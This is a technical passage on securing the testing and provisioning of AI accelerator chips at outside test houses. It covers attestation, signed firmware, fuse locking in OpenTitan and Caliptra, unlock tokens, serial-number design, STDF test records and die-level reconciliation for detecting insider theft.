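The standard technical answer is remote attestation, which uses a small security chip on the tester's motherboard. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece and records the hash in the chip before running that piece. The chip then signs the list of hashes, along with a random number from the designer, using a key that administrators can't extract. If someone has replaced the operating system or the tester software, the list will differ from the approved one.

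Attestation would be a big improvement but laborious. The designer would need a current list of approved hashes for every operating-system patch, driver and release of the tester software. The chain would have to extend to the test program itself, or B could run on an otherwise perfect system. Attestation records only what the computer loaded, so an attacker may still alter a program later in memory. It also shifts much of the trust to the tester's maker, whose software the designer has to accept as sound.

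A designer can avoid part of the problem by installing and administering its own testers at the test house. This is expensive, and the test house's staff still have physical access to the testers. A cheaper measure is to buy back some shipped chips and compare their fuses with the records. This checks the result instead of the program, and it doesn't cover chips that never shipped.

### When the chip accepts only signed firmware

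The chip under test is also a computer, and the test house does not administer it. The designer can build a public key into the chip's read-only memory, which the foundry makes as part of the silicon. Permanent code on the chip uses this key to check the designer's signature on any firmware the tester sends, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Even an administrator who can alter every file on the tester cannot make the chip run altered firmware.

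This is most useful if the signed firmware also writes the fuses. The chip's fuse circuits must then accept commands only from the chip's own processor, not from the test port. With this restriction, an altered test program can write fuses only through firmware operations that the designer has allowed.

The earliest tests at wafer sort run before anyone knows whether the processor works, so they can't depend on firmware and use scan patterns instead. If those patterns can reach the processor or the fuse circuits, an attacker can bypass the signature check.

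The tester could also load outdated firmware onto a new chip. Designers often store a minimum version number in fuses so that a chip rejects earlier releases, but on a new chip those fuses are still blank, so it would accept even the oldest firmware the designer ever signed for it. The designer can limit this by putting a minimum version in the read-only memory, though raising it later means changing the silicon.

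The signature also doesn't cover the chip's power, clock and temperature, which the tester still controls. A very short drop in voltage at the right moment can make a processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a bad signature. Attackers normally need special equipment for this, but a tester is built to control voltage and timing precisely. If the tester supplies the voltage for writing fuses, a wrong setting can also leave them badly written.

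The tester also supplies the firmware's inputs. If genuine firmware writes any identifier it receives, an altered test program can give two chips the same identifier. The designer can prevent this by signing each identifier for a particular chip and having the firmware check the signature. But the tester can still withhold the firmware, run it twice or cut the power halfway through.

Results also leave the chip through the tester, so an altered program can replace a public key or drop a log entry. Encrypting the results would hide them but not stop a replacement. The designer needs to verify that a message came from a genuine chip, but a new chip may not yet have a key the designer recognises.

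A chip has no control over how it is sorted. An accelerator that runs only signed firmware, writes its fuses correctly and passes every test will still be dropped in the scrap tray if the tester sends the handler the wrong bin number.

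## Writing, checking and locking the fuses

Because a fuse write is permanent, engineers write fuses in a fixed order, read them back and then lock them. Chip companies rarely publish their procedures, so the best public accounts come from two open-source designs. OpenTitan is a small security chip, and Caliptra is a block of security circuits that designers build into larger chips. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes Caliptra, intends the full version for data-centre processors, including GPUs and TPUs (*Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification*, 2025). The procedure for any particular accelerator may differ from both.

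### How the chip stores a bit for good

In one common kind of fuse, each bit is a thin conducting strip. A short, strong current displaces material in the strip and raises its resistance. In another kind, the antifuse, a raised voltage creates a conducting path through a thin insulating layer. In both kinds, a sensing circuit reads the result as a 0 or a 1, and no later pulse can turn a 1 back into a 0.

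The tester usually writes fuses through a controller on the chip. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, software checks that the controller is idle, sends it 32 bits of data and an address, issues the write command and waits. It then checks for an error code and moves on to the next word. Software writes secret values 64 bits at a time because the controller scrambles them with a cipher that works on 64-bit blocks.

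The controller also stores check bits with each word, which let the chip correct small reading errors. They are one reason software should never write a word twice, even to add a few ones. The check bits for the new value may need a 1 to turn back into a 0, which a fuse cannot do, so they would no longer match the data. OpenTitan warns that this can make the whole chip useless. Its controller checks that a location is blank before writing and returns an error if it is not.

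Software reads a word back by sending the controller an address and a read command. But many settings take effect only after a restart, because the chip copies them into registers when it powers up. If a tester writes one of these settings and checks the chip's behaviour before restarting it, the old setting will still be in effect.

Each lock covers a group of fuses, called a partition. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the fuse controller describes the lock as a digest, a short number computed from the partition's contents and stored beside them. Once the digest is nonzero, the controller blocks further writes to that partition and, if the partition is secret, also blocks software from reading it. The digest always stays readable, so the tester can confirm that the lock worked and scrap the chip if it didn't.

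For partitions that hold secrets or hardware settings, the chip recomputes the digest at each power-up and keeps the partition's outputs at safe default values if the result differs from the stored digest. A match shows only that the contents have not changed since locking, so values that were wrong when locked will also pass.

The order of these steps matters. Nobody can read back a secret after locking it, so any direct check has to come first. OpenTitan keeps some of the raw material for its keys in flash memory, and software loses access to that part of the flash when it locks the root key, so the material has to be written before then. Secrets should go in only after the scan chains have closed, because open scan chains could expose them.

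Some chips enforce in hardware the order in which their locking fuses are blown. Microchip's *Security Fuses* describes a chip with four of these fuses. Microchip blows the first at its own factory to lock the lot history code. The other three must be blown in a set order, and any attempt to blow one out of order fails.

### The Caliptra sequence

*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, explains that Caliptra stores its life-cycle state in a 48-byte field of fuses that can only count upwards. The tester requests each change of state through the chip's test port. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* starts with a die on which every fuse reads 0. This die is in the raw state, in which only the life-cycle controller responds to the tester.

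1. The tester sends an unlock token, and the die enters the first test-unlocked state. This opens its processors and scan chains, and the tester runs the first wafer-sort tests.

2. The tester writes eleven life-cycle tokens of 16 bytes each, along with a 64-byte token that can open debug functions during manufacturing. More wafer-sort tests follow. Caliptra has eight test-unlocked states and eight test-locked ones, so a company can lock the chips before shipping them to another site and unlock them on arrival.

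3. The tester uses one of the new tokens to move the chip to the manufacturing state, which closes the scan chains.

4. The tester writes most of the remaining fuses. They include 48-byte hashes of the public keys that the chip will use to check its firmware, and hashes of up to eight keys that can authorise debugging after production. The chip also receives a 64-byte device secret seed, from which it derives its device key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) gives the job of writing the seed to Caliptra's permanent code, so the tester requests the write but does not carry it out.

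5. The tester collects a certificate request from the chip and passes it to an HSM.

6. The tester moves the chip to one of two production states. In the first, someone with the right signing key can still reopen some debug functions. In the second, nobody can.

The guide is unclear about debug access in the manufacturing state. According to its text, debug access opens again in this state, but its table of access rights keeps the processors' debug ports closed until someone uses the manufacturing debug token. The table describes the safer arrangement, because the secret seed is written to the chip during this state. A designer should find out which version the finished silicon follows.

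The second problem is that the guide's list of steps for the tester has no locking step, although the guide tells engineers to lock the partition that holds the production debug keys before the chip leaves the manufacturing state. An engineer who turned that list into a test program could leave partitions unlocked. It would be sensible for the program to read every digest before it requests the move to production.

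### OpenTitan's four stages

OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* divides the work into four stages, named after what the fuses contain. An "empty" chip has nothing written outside its life-cycle fields. An "initialized" chip has its test tokens. An "individualized" chip also has its device identifier and hardware and software settings. A "personalized" chip has everything, including the keys that scramble its memories and the root key its identity is based on.

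OpenTitan differs from Caliptra mainly in when the secret is written. It has no manufacturing state between test and production. The chip moves to production, which closes its scan and debug functions, before it accepts a root key. (A separate development state also accepts one but leaves debugging open.) Moving to production first seems better for a chip at an outside test house, since the staff can't use the test port to observe the key being written.

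The protection is weaker against someone who reaches the chip earlier. While the chip is in a test state, its circuits stop software from writing the root key, but OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller says an attacker could bypass this through the scan chains. OpenTitan's order also means that a chip can be in the production state without an identity. The chip determines whether it has an identity by checking if the root key's partition is locked, so a tester needs to check the lock as well as the state.

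| Fuse group | State when written in Caliptra | State when written in OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Test and exit tokens | Test-unlocked | Test-unlocked |
| Token for reopening returned chips | Test-unlocked | Production or development |
| Device identifier | Manufacturing, among the certificate attributes | Test-unlocked, at wafer sort |
| Device secret | Manufacturing | Production or development |
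| Vendor-defined or product settings | Production | Production or development |
| Revocation of firmware keys | After shipment | After shipment |

### Who sees the unlock tokens

Some of the data a tester writes into chips does not need to be secret. Digital Content Protection (2025), which runs a copy-protection scheme for digital video, describes test houses writing identity certificates into chips. It sees no extra risk of exposure, because the certificates contain no manufacturing secrets. Unlock tokens are more sensitive because anyone who knows one can use it.

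The first token, which takes a chip out of the raw state, is the same for every chip of a design. The designer builds the value this token is checked against into the circuits, so changing it means making new silicon. The designer can make the tokens for leaving a locked test state and for entering production either unique to each chip or shared. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* requires a unique token only for returned chips, which the designer may need to reopen to find out why they failed.

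OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* states that the tokens reach each die in clear text. Anyone who controls the tester can therefore record them. This includes system administrators, engineers who can edit the test program and anyone who has added wiring to a probe card. The specification assumes that neither the foundry nor the test house can keep device secrets or signing keys confidential, but its list of protected secrets doesn't include tokens.

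| Token in OpenTitan | Who can see it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw unlock | Anyone with the wafer-sort program or control of that tester | The first test state, on every chip of the design |
| Test unlock | Anyone who controls a tester that unlocks chips after transport | All test and debug functions |
| Test exit | Anyone who controls the tester that moves chips to production | The production or development state |
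| Return unlock | The designer, and the test house if it handles the token in clear text | All test and debug functions on one shipped chip |

Someone who has taken untested wafers can use a leaked raw unlock token to find the working dies on them. The token reveals no secrets, because a raw die doesn't contain any yet.

The exit token may matter more for unrecorded chips. A chip without it stays in a test state, and an OpenTitan chip can't use its identity keys in that state. If the designer's server issues a different exit token for each chip, the number issued should cap the number of chips that reach production. An insider could exceed the cap by altering the program that writes the token fuses to write a token the insider chose. The designer's token would then fail on that chip, but nobody would notice if the chip never appeared in the records.

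A designer can reduce the exposure by giving the first site only hashes. The chip hashes any token it receives and compares the result with the fuses, so the fuses need to store only the hash. OpenTitan's factory code works this way for the two test tokens, as its *individualize.c* shows. If one company does wafer sort and another does final test, the first can write the hash without learning the token that the second will use. The second company still sees the token because its tester has to send it.

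Hashing should also stop someone who copies the raw token's stored value out of the circuit design, since that value is only a hash. However, OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* for the life-cycle controller describes an optional temporary unlock, lasting until the chip loses power, in which the chip skips the hashing step and expects the hash itself. On a chip with that option, a copy of the hash seems to be enough to perform the temporary unlock.

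Attackers can't realistically guess a token, because tokens are 128 bits long and OpenTitan allows a combined total of 24 state changes and attempts over a chip's life. It counts each attempt before checking the token, so cutting the power at the right moment doesn't give them an extra try. The limit can also hurt an honest test house, because a faulty retry loop that keeps sending the wrong token will use up the allowance and leave a good chip stuck in its current state.

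The token for returned chips needs special care because it still works after the chip has shipped. Caliptra's tester writes it early, with the test tokens, while OpenTitan's is written with the root key. Both designs limit the harm if the token leaks. OpenTitan erases the owner's data before it reopens a chip, and it mixes the life-cycle state into its key calculations, so a reopened chip can't recreate the keys it had in production. Caliptra's hardware specification calls for wiping secrets whenever debugging is on.

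### Feature and repair fuses

Other fuses turn parts of the chip on or off. They can disable an accelerator's dead cores or limit a fully working chip to a lower grade. OpenTitan sets its product-specific fuses after the chip has left the test states, and it has a separate partition for hardware switches. One of these switches controls whether the processor can run code from its working memory.

Fuses change in only one direction, so it matters whether a 1 disables or enables a core. If a 1 disables a core, writing more fuses can't bring it back. If a 1 enables a core, the partition must be locked, because anyone who can still write to it could turn a cheap chip into an expensive one. OpenTitan's designers recommend treating both all zeros and all ones as invalid where possible, so that a blank or badly disturbed fuse array doesn't switch anything on.

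Some fuse writing legitimately happens after a chip has shipped. Caliptra's owners can revoke old firmware keys, for example. According to an Nvidia notice about its Hopper generation of AI accelerators, diagnostic software can write fuses to permanently disable a faulty channel to the HBM3 memory beside the processor. The customer runs these diagnostics before deciding whether to return the part, and many repaired accelerators can stay in service.

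These accelerators support remote attestation, and the repair changes the hardware measurements they report. Nvidia drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new measurements, so attestation failed on repaired parts as though someone had tampered with them. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability and advises customers to upgrade the driver.

So a designer can't treat every difference between a chip's fuses and its factory record as tampering. The record needs to list which fuses may change and what values they may take. Otherwise a verifier will either reject good accelerators or get used to ignoring mismatches, which would help anyone who had tampered with a chip. The repair fuses also have to stay writable in the field, so they should be in a different partition from the identity.

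Nvidia's notice covers only repairs, so it doesn't show how the company limits the slower accelerators it has built to comply with export rules.

### What goes wrong and how it shows

A write can fail partway if the chip resets, the power drops or the write voltage is wrong. The chip's uncalibrated clock can also cause problems early in testing, so OpenTitan lets the tester supply an external one. It also reserves a partition for test writes, which can reveal a faulty fuse array before the tester writes anything important.

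A badly damaged word is easy to find, because reading it produces an error or the wrong value. Damage to the life-cycle fuses is even easier to find, because OpenTitan treats any pattern it doesn't recognise as an invalid state and shuts down every function. A weak bit is easier to miss, because the controller corrects it, returns the right data and reports a "correctable" error. A poorly written test program might ignore that error, and the chip would then ship with less margin for the next one.

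An unlocked partition has a digest of zero. Some unlocked partitions also cause visible failures. If OpenTitan's token partition is unlocked, the chip rejects the state changes that need those tokens, and if the root key's partition is unlocked, the chip supplies no valid key. Unlocked settings are more dangerous because the chip works normally. For example, if a Caliptra chip leaves the factory with blank, unlocked slots for production debug keys, someone who later gains write access to those fuses could add their own key and use it to get debug access. The test house could have caught this only by checking the digest.

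A chip can show no sign that its secret is already known. Engineers often use placeholder secrets while they debug a new product. Microchip, for instance, uses dummy secrets for prototypes and the customer's real ones for verification units and production. If an engineering version of the test program reaches the production line, thousands of chips may receive the same placeholder. Each would pass every functional test and could obtain a valid certificate. A random number generator that outputs only zeros would cause a similar problem.

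Once the secret is locked, the designer can no longer read it, but chips with the same secret will normally produce the same public key. Searching the registry for repeated public keys is therefore an easy and effective way to find shared secrets. It won't detect a secret that is different on every chip but known to an insider, which is the copying problem described earlier. OpenTitan's factory code rejects an all-zero device identifier, but that check doesn't test the secret.

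Some chips stay in a test state because the tester skipped the last transition or the chip rejected it. The tester can always read the state through the life-cycle controller, even on a locked chip, so the test house has little excuse for missing this. Software may also reveal the problem. Trusted Firmware-M's *Platform Provisioning*, which documents open-source security firmware for small processors, explains that a device still in the assembly-and-test state tries to write its own keys instead of starting up. A Caliptra chip left in the manufacturing state would be harder to spot from its behaviour. It may already have a secret and a certificate, but anyone with its manufacturing debug token could still open it for debugging.

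The last failure comes from running the same chip through the program twice, perhaps because an operator reloaded a tray or the tester crashed. If the first pass stopped before locking the identifier, the second may corrupt it, as in the earlier retest example. But if the first pass finished, OpenTitan's factory code detects that the partition is locked, skips the write and reports success.

That report can mislead the designer. If the tester requests a fresh identifier, 1002, for a chip that already contains 1001, the code skips the locked partition without comparing the two numbers. The tester's log may then record 1002 for a chip that will always report 1001. The code's final check confirms only that the partitions are locked, and a comment in the code marks the identifier comparison as still to be done. Tokens can be mismatched in the same way, leaving the designer's database with tokens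 that don't open the chip. The remedy is for the tester to read the identifier from the chip, log that value, and stop if it differs from the one the server issued.

Both designs offer a scrap state for rejected chips that can still compute, and the tester can request it from any working state without a token. OpenTitan chips then permanently stop running code, and Caliptra erases the secrets in its fuses. A designer who uses Caliptra probably also has to make the scrap state disable the accelerator's own cores, or a scrapped chip might still be able to compute after losing its identity.

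## Assigning serial numbers and accounting for every die

Each chip needs its own serial number, and the designer needs to know what happened to every die, including the rejects. A serial number is of little use as evidence unless the records show which die received it, and a count of dies is easy to falsify if nobody can tell the dies apart.

### How an identifier is composed

OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a 256-bit device identifier with two halves. The first half describes the chip's origin in a format common to all OpenTitan chips. The second is for data that a particular product needs, such as the serial number format for SIM cards.

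| Bits | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The company that creates the chip | Assigned by the OpenTitan project |
| 16 | The product | Assigned by that company |
| 64 | The individual chip | Assigned by that company |
| 32 | CRC-32 checksum | Calculated from the 96 bits above |
| 128 | Product-specific data | Depends on the product |

OpenTitan suggests that the 64-bit number could encode the wafer lot and the die's position on the wafer. The encoding should also include the wafer number, since a lot of 25 wafers has 25 dies at each position. The die from lot 5120, wafer 8, column 3, row 5 might then be numbered 5120080305. Chipmakers already use this scheme. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number made of the lot, wafer and coordinates, which the company writes during a chip's first test. Microchip's *Signature Row* lists the same components for a microcontroller's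 serial number.

OpenTitan's other suggestion is to hash the chip's details and check the result against the numbers already in use. A designer could also draw the numbers at random.

Position-based numbers make the records easier to check because the designer can list all 1,500 valid numbers for a lot of 1,500 dies before testing starts and refuse any others. But an insider can produce the same list, and the numbers of rejected dies look as valid as the rest, so the designer also has to check the log entry for each die. Random numbers are hard to guess and don't show competitors how many chips the designer makes, but they can't be used to trace a chip's origin unless a database links each number to a die.

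OpenTitan also includes the identifier in the calculation of the chip's keys, so changing the identifier would change the keys. If the identifier is all zeros, the key circuits don't work. An outsider can't see that calculation and has to rely on the certificate to link the identifier to the key.

### A checksum anyone can compute

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the remainder. CRC-32 keeps a 32-bit remainder.

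In a much smaller example, a chip has a four-bit serial number and a three-bit checksum, and the fixed divisor is 1011. To compute the checksum of serial number 1101, a computer adds three zeros to the end and divides, leaving a remainder of 001. The chip stores 1101 and 001. If a weak fuse later makes the serial number read as 1100, the computer recalculates the checksum, gets 010 instead of 001 and reports an error.

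An insider who wants a chip to have the number 1100 can do the same division and write 1100 and 010. The computer accepts the number because the checksum is correct.

CRCs are designed to detect errors, and Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the American aviation regulator, found them generally better at this than simpler checksums. But the report assumes that errors flip bits at random, whereas a forger changes them deliberately. Packt's *MAC versus CRC* explains that an attacker can compute a matching CRC for any message because the calculation uses no secret.

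An attacker can change a message and correct its checksum without knowing the whole message. In the small example, flipping the last bit of the serial number flips the last two bits of the checksum, whatever the other bits are. *Message Authentication in WEP* discusses this property in an early Wi-Fi security system that used CRC-32 to check whether messages were genuine, and calls CRCs useless against malicious errors.

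A designer could replace the CRC with a MAC, which does depend on a secret key. A 32-bit MAC would fit in the same space, and a random guess would pass only once in about 4.3 billion attempts. This would stop an insider without the key from inventing a valid number, but someone could still copy a genuine number and its MAC from one chip to another.

The CRC catches even accidental errors only if some software checks it. OpenTitan's *device_id.rs* reads the CRC as another field and doesn't recalculate it. The factory routine that writes the identifier compares it with a copy in the chip's flash memory, if there is one, but doesn't check the CRC either. The routine also can't detect whether another chip has the same number, because that requires a list of all the numbers.

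### What the tester records

Most testers can save their results in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF), which Teradyne developed and much of the industry adopted. An STDF file is a series of short binary records. According to *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) V4* (2007), the main ones for tracing a chip are:

- The master information record, which appears once per file. It gives the lot, the product, the name and revision of the test program, the tester and the operator. It also has a code for the mode, such as P for production or E for engineering.
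- The wafer records, which mark the start and end of each wafer and can count the dies tested, retested and passed.
- The part results record, which appears each time the tester finishes a chip. It gives the bin number, whether the chip passed, the die's column and row, and the test time in milliseconds. It also has a "part ID" field and a "part text" field. The 2007 version lets the tester add the chip's electronic identifier to the end of the part text.

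Other records contain individual measurements and their limits.

The format requires only five kinds of record, which describe the file, the format version, the lot and the totals. Part results are optional, so a file can give a total of 978 passing chips without listing any of them. Within a part result, the coordinates, part ID and part text are also optional, although the specification recommends including either the coordinates or the part ID. A designer who wants to trace every chip should specify the necessary fields in the contract and reject files that leave them blank.

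Files can also be incomplete by accident. The tester can write to the file during testing, so a crash may leave it unfinished. Semiconductor Engineering's *Introduction to Test Data Formats* lists missing records among the most common problems with STDF data.

### Where each entry comes from

Only some of the entries are measurements. Others come from another machine, a settings file or an operator.

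| Entry | Usual source | Can it be blank? |
|---|---|---|
| Lot number | Operator's keyboard or barcode scanner, or factory software | No |
| Program name | The loaded test program | No |
| Program revision | The loaded test program | Yes |
| Operator's name | Operator's login or keyboard | Yes |
| Tester's serial number | A stored setting | Yes |
| Start time | The tester's clock | No |
| Die's column and row | The prober | Yes |
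| Part ID and part text | The prober or handler, the tester's software or the test program | Yes |
| Bin number | The test program's binning rules | No |

The part ID may be unrelated to the device identifier, despite its name. According to *Customizing STDF PRR Field Values (TSM)*, a manual from NI, another tester maker, the prober or handler can supply the part ID. If it doesn't, NI's software numbers the chips in sequence by default, so a part ID of 17 may mean only that the chip was seventeenth in the sequence. The test program can overwrite both the part ID and the part text, so an altered program could log one identifier and write another into the fuses.

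Some entries about the equipment are also easy to change. Roos Instruments' *STDF and ATDF Field Definitions* explains how staff can edit the tester's name and serial number in the software. NI's software takes the test temperature from the lot settings and the load board's number from the station settings, so an error in those settings produces an error in the record.

STDF has no record type for a signature. It has an optional audit-trail record, where software can note that it changed the file, but someone falsifying the data would leave that record out. By default, Roos Instruments testers save STDF files in an ordinary local folder, and anyone with permission to write to it can edit a file before it reaches the designer.

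Sending each result to the designer's server as soon as the tester produces it would help more than having the test house sign each finished file, which could already contain false entries. With immediate sending, an insider would have to falsify the result during the test and couldn't wait to see which chips were worth stealing.

Newer standards may make live reporting easier. Roos (2022), in *New Standards on Test Cell Data and Events*, describes one for test databases and one for messages about events on the tester. They were the first additions to the industry's tester-data standards since the 2007 version of STDF.

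### Following a die into its package

A wafer map is a grid that shows the bin number of every die on a wafer. After wafer sort, the assembly machines use it to pick out the good dies. The map is also the last record that identifies a die directly by its position, because the wafer is then cut apart.

UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) explains how a test house can track a die from wafer to package. UTAC engraves a barcode on each substrate, the base that holds a group of dies during packaging. When a machine moves a die from the wafer to the substrate, UTAC's servers store both positions. Later machines read the substrate's barcode and add their own data. Before cutting the substrate into separate packages, UTAC marks each package with a tiny square barcode. The note is about automotive chips, and an accelerator's package is more complex, but the designer needs the same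 links between wafer, substrate and package.

The package barcode can still be read if the chip is dead, while the fuses can normally be read only on a working chip. But it is much easier to put a false mark on a package than to change locked fuses, so it makes sense to record both and check that they match.

The links break if two machines number the positions differently. Suppose a wafer map has 8 columns and 10 rows, and the assembly machine's map is rotated 180 degrees. The die in column 2, row 3 becomes the die in column 7, row 8. Sun (2026) warns in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that coordinates from wafer test probably don't match those in E142, the standard for these maps. The test coordinates depend on the prober and its settings, while assembly machines use only E142 coordinates. SEMI, the trade association that publishes the standard, planned to vote between August and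 September 2026 on a method for converting between them.

An identifier written at wafer sort is a good check on these links, because the tester can read the fuses at final test and compare the result with the position in the assembly records.

The test house collects all of this in its production database, which the industry calls a manufacturing execution system. In an example from Critical Manufacturing, which sells such software, the database stores, for each of the 520 dies on a wafer, a name, the bin numbers from several steps, and where the die came from and where it went.

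The database also lets people make corrections. A tutorial from Critical Manufacturing includes changing bin codes and then synchronising the quantities. Staff need this function when a test was wrong, but a thief could also use it to mark ten good dies as rejects, and the totals would still add up. The designer should compare the database with the tester's original files and ask for the reason for each difference.

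### Standards for sharing the records

SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23, 2019) sets minimum requirements for tracing a single chip from manufacturing to the finished system. It covers electronic identifiers and package barcodes, and applies to packages with several chips. Its main purpose is to help companies find the cause of failures.

In a description of the draft by SEMI, the foundry sends its manufacturing reports directly to the designer instead of through the test house, because the designer may not want the test house to know what each die does. This also improves security if the reports include the number of wafers, since the designer then has a starting count that the test house can't alter.

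NIST, the American standards agency, published a more general framework in September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, proposes that companies share records of supply-chain events and link them cryptographically, so others can verify the sequence. Each company keeps its own data and discloses only what is necessary, without a central database. NIST announced the final version in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* while the sample software was still under review.

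The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that an earlier draft of the framework left out contract manufacturers and companies that design chips but don't make them, the two parties in this arrangement. It also argued that tracing chips can't reliably detect tampering by skilled attackers. This seems right, since linked records make it hard to change old entries but don't ensure that new ones are accurate. If a tester logs a good chip as a failure, the framework will preserve the false result.

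The association also asked NIST to leave records of splitting and modifying goods to each manufacturer. Companies have good reasons to protect such data, but a designer can't account for every die without knowing how the test house split a lot, so it will probably have to get those records through its own contract.

### Working through one lot

Reconciliation means checking that every die the test house received was shipped, scrapped, held for a decision or retained for later use. The invented lot from the earlier example has 25 wafers with 60 dies each, so its reconciliation must account for 1,500 dies.

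| Stage | Dies in | Failed or lost | Dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Assembly | 1,050 | 21 | 1,029 |
| Final test | 1,029 | 51 | 978 |

The test house ships 978 chips. The other 522 should be in the scrap, and 978 plus 522 makes 1,500, so the count balances.

If an insider logs ten good chips as failures at final test and takes them, the log shows 61 failures and 968 shipped chips. The total is still 1,500 because the ten false entries account for the ten missing chips. A later section covers documented cases of staff stealing chips and falsifying test records.

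The designer could not reliably detect ten extra failures from the reject rate, because lots from honest test houses also vary by chance. The reject rate at final test has risen from about 5.0 percent (51 of 1,029) to about 5.9 percent (61 of 1,029). If each chip has a 5 percent chance of failing, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,029 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 7 chips. Ten extra failures are only about 1.4 standard deviations, and roughly one lot in eleven from an honest test house would have at least that many. A designer who investigated every lot with that many failures would spend most of the time on false alarms.

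Over a hundred lots, the theft should be much easier to see. The designer would expect about 5,100 failures, give or take 70, and the log would show 6,100. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference.

However, this works only if the designer knows that the true reject rate is 5.0 percent. If the insider has been stealing since the first lot, the records have always shown 5.9 percent, so that rate looks normal. The designer's engineers might even expect 6 percent for a new package.

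Reject rates also vary for reasons that affect many lots at once. A worn socket, a tighter limit or a change at the foundry can raise the rate for months, whereas random variation between individual lots would mostly average out over a hundred lots. The STDF specification noted in 2007 that most yield loss now came from systematic interactions between the design and the manufacturing process rather than from random defects. A lasting rise of one percentage point could therefore easily have an innocent explanation.

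Comparing testers within a lot avoids some of this problem. If the test house spreads a lot randomly over four testers, all four receive chips of about the same quality. A consistently higher reject rate on one tester is worth investigating, because it means either a technical fault or a dishonest user. The comparison won't reveal an insider who steals equally from all four.

A more direct approach is to reconcile individual dies as well as totals:

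1. The designer lists all 1,500 positions, using the foundry's wafer count and the layout of the wafer.
2. It marks each position as passed or failed at wafer sort.
3. It uses the assembly records to link each die that passed to a package.
4. It links each package to a final-test result and, if the chip has one, a device identifier.
5. It checks that each die ends up in exactly one place: the shipping list, the scrap list, the held stock or the retained stock.

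This exposes a die that failed wafer sort but later appears in a finished package, or a package that appears on both the shipping and scrap lists. It can't expose the ten false failures, because each has a complete and consistent record. To detect those, someone has to count the packages in the scrap bin, which contains only 51 from final test although the log lists 61.

The insider could fill the gap with ten rejects from another lot, so an inspector needs to check the packages as well as count them. The inspector can scan the barcodes, read the fuses of chips that still respond, and retest a sample to see whether chips in the scrap really fail. These checks have to happen before the test house destroys the scrap, ideally with a witness from the designer.

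### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Even an honest test house will often have records that don't match at first. Its staff will learn to alter the numbers so they match if the designer treats every mismatch as suspicious, but an insider can use the usual explanations to hide misconduct if the designer accepts them all.

When chips are retested, the file contains more results than chips. Suppose 80 of the 1,029 chips in the invented lot fail at first and are all retested, and 29 of them pass the second time. The file then has 1,109 part results. According to NI's *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) Log (TSM)*, its files keep a part result for every run, but most summary counts include only the last retest, while the summary of individual tests counts every run. The totals in a file can therefore differ even if nobody has falsified it.

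STDF has a flag to show that a new result replaces an earlier one for the same part ID or coordinates. NI's software keeps the same part ID for a retest by default, but engineers can make it assign a new one, which would make a retested chip look like two chips.

An insider could abuse the flag by retesting a good chip under conditions that make it fail. Software that keeps only the latest result would then count the chip as a reject. But the earlier pass remains in the file unless someone deletes it. Test houses have little reason to retest a chip that passed, so the designer should look closely at any pass followed by a failure under the same conditions.

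**Split and merged lots** move chips from one lot's count to another's. If the trays hold 24 chips each, the 978 good chips fill 40 trays with 18 left over. The test house may ship the 960 chips in full trays and add the other 18 to the next lot, so the first lot looks 18 short and the next looks 18 over. The designer needs a record of both lot numbers and, preferably, the identifiers of the 18 chips.

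Scrapped dies don't always have a test result. If someone drops a wafer before wafer sort, the count loses 60 dies that were never tested. Dies that crack in assembly may have unreadable identifiers. The test house should keep the pieces or at least photograph them, because if it only required a written note, someone could steal a whole wafer and report it as broken.

Engineering samples are probably the best cover for theft because they are often working chips. Engineers take them to investigate failures, compare testers or run long reliability tests. The tester may log them in engineering mode, outside the production records. Some samples return to stock, some go to the designer, and the tests destroy others. A missing chip can otherwise be listed as "with engineering" indefinitely, so each sample needs a named person who must return it or prove its destruction by a set date.

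Each mismatch should have a reason and a deadline. The 18 leftover chips should appear in the next shipment, and a retested chip should have an earlier result under the same identity. Mismatches that remain open after the deadline should be investigated, even if there are only a few.

### What a duplicate serial number means

The designer should also search its registry for repeated identifiers. If the numbers are random and long enough, a match is strong evidence against an accidental duplicate. For n random 64-bit numbers, the chance of any accidental duplicate is about n² / (2 × 2⁶⁴), which is about 3 in a million for ten million chips.

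Shorter numbers would make the same search almost useless. If ten million chips had random 32-bit numbers, more than 11,000 pairs of chips would share a number by chance, and a forged number would be hard to spot among them.

Position-based numbers should never repeat, because two dies can't occupy the same place on the same wafer. They can still appear to repeat if software drops part of the number. One of the two Texas Instruments registers contains only the lower ten bits of the lot number. If the lots have consecutive numbers, software that reads only this register will get the same values again after 1,024 lots.

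A duplicate serial number shows that something went wrong but not whether anyone was dishonest. The server may have issued the same number twice after a crash, the random number generator may be faulty, or an engineer may have left a fixed test value in the program. An insider may also have submitted a false record under a real chip's number.

If two records have the same identifier and the same public key, the test house most likely sent the record twice, perhaps after a network fault. If the keys differ, either two chips have the same number or someone has submitted two keys for one chip. The second case could be an attempt to create a fraudulent identity, but an honest retest could also cause it if the chip generated a new key each time.

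It is safer for the designer to suspend both records until someone has checked the test logs and, if possible, the chip itself. The first record may be false, because a forger could have submitted it before the real chip finished testing. If one of the chips has already shipped, suspending its record may mean asking a customer to take an accelerator out of service.

The absence of duplicates in the registry is much weaker evidence, because copied identities and unrecorded chips add no entry. A minted identity that uses a scrapped die's number adds only one entry, so it doesn't create a duplicate either. To find such a number, the designer has to compare the registry with the scrap list, and it can trust that list only if someone has checked the scrap.

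## Creating the device key and returning the enrollment record

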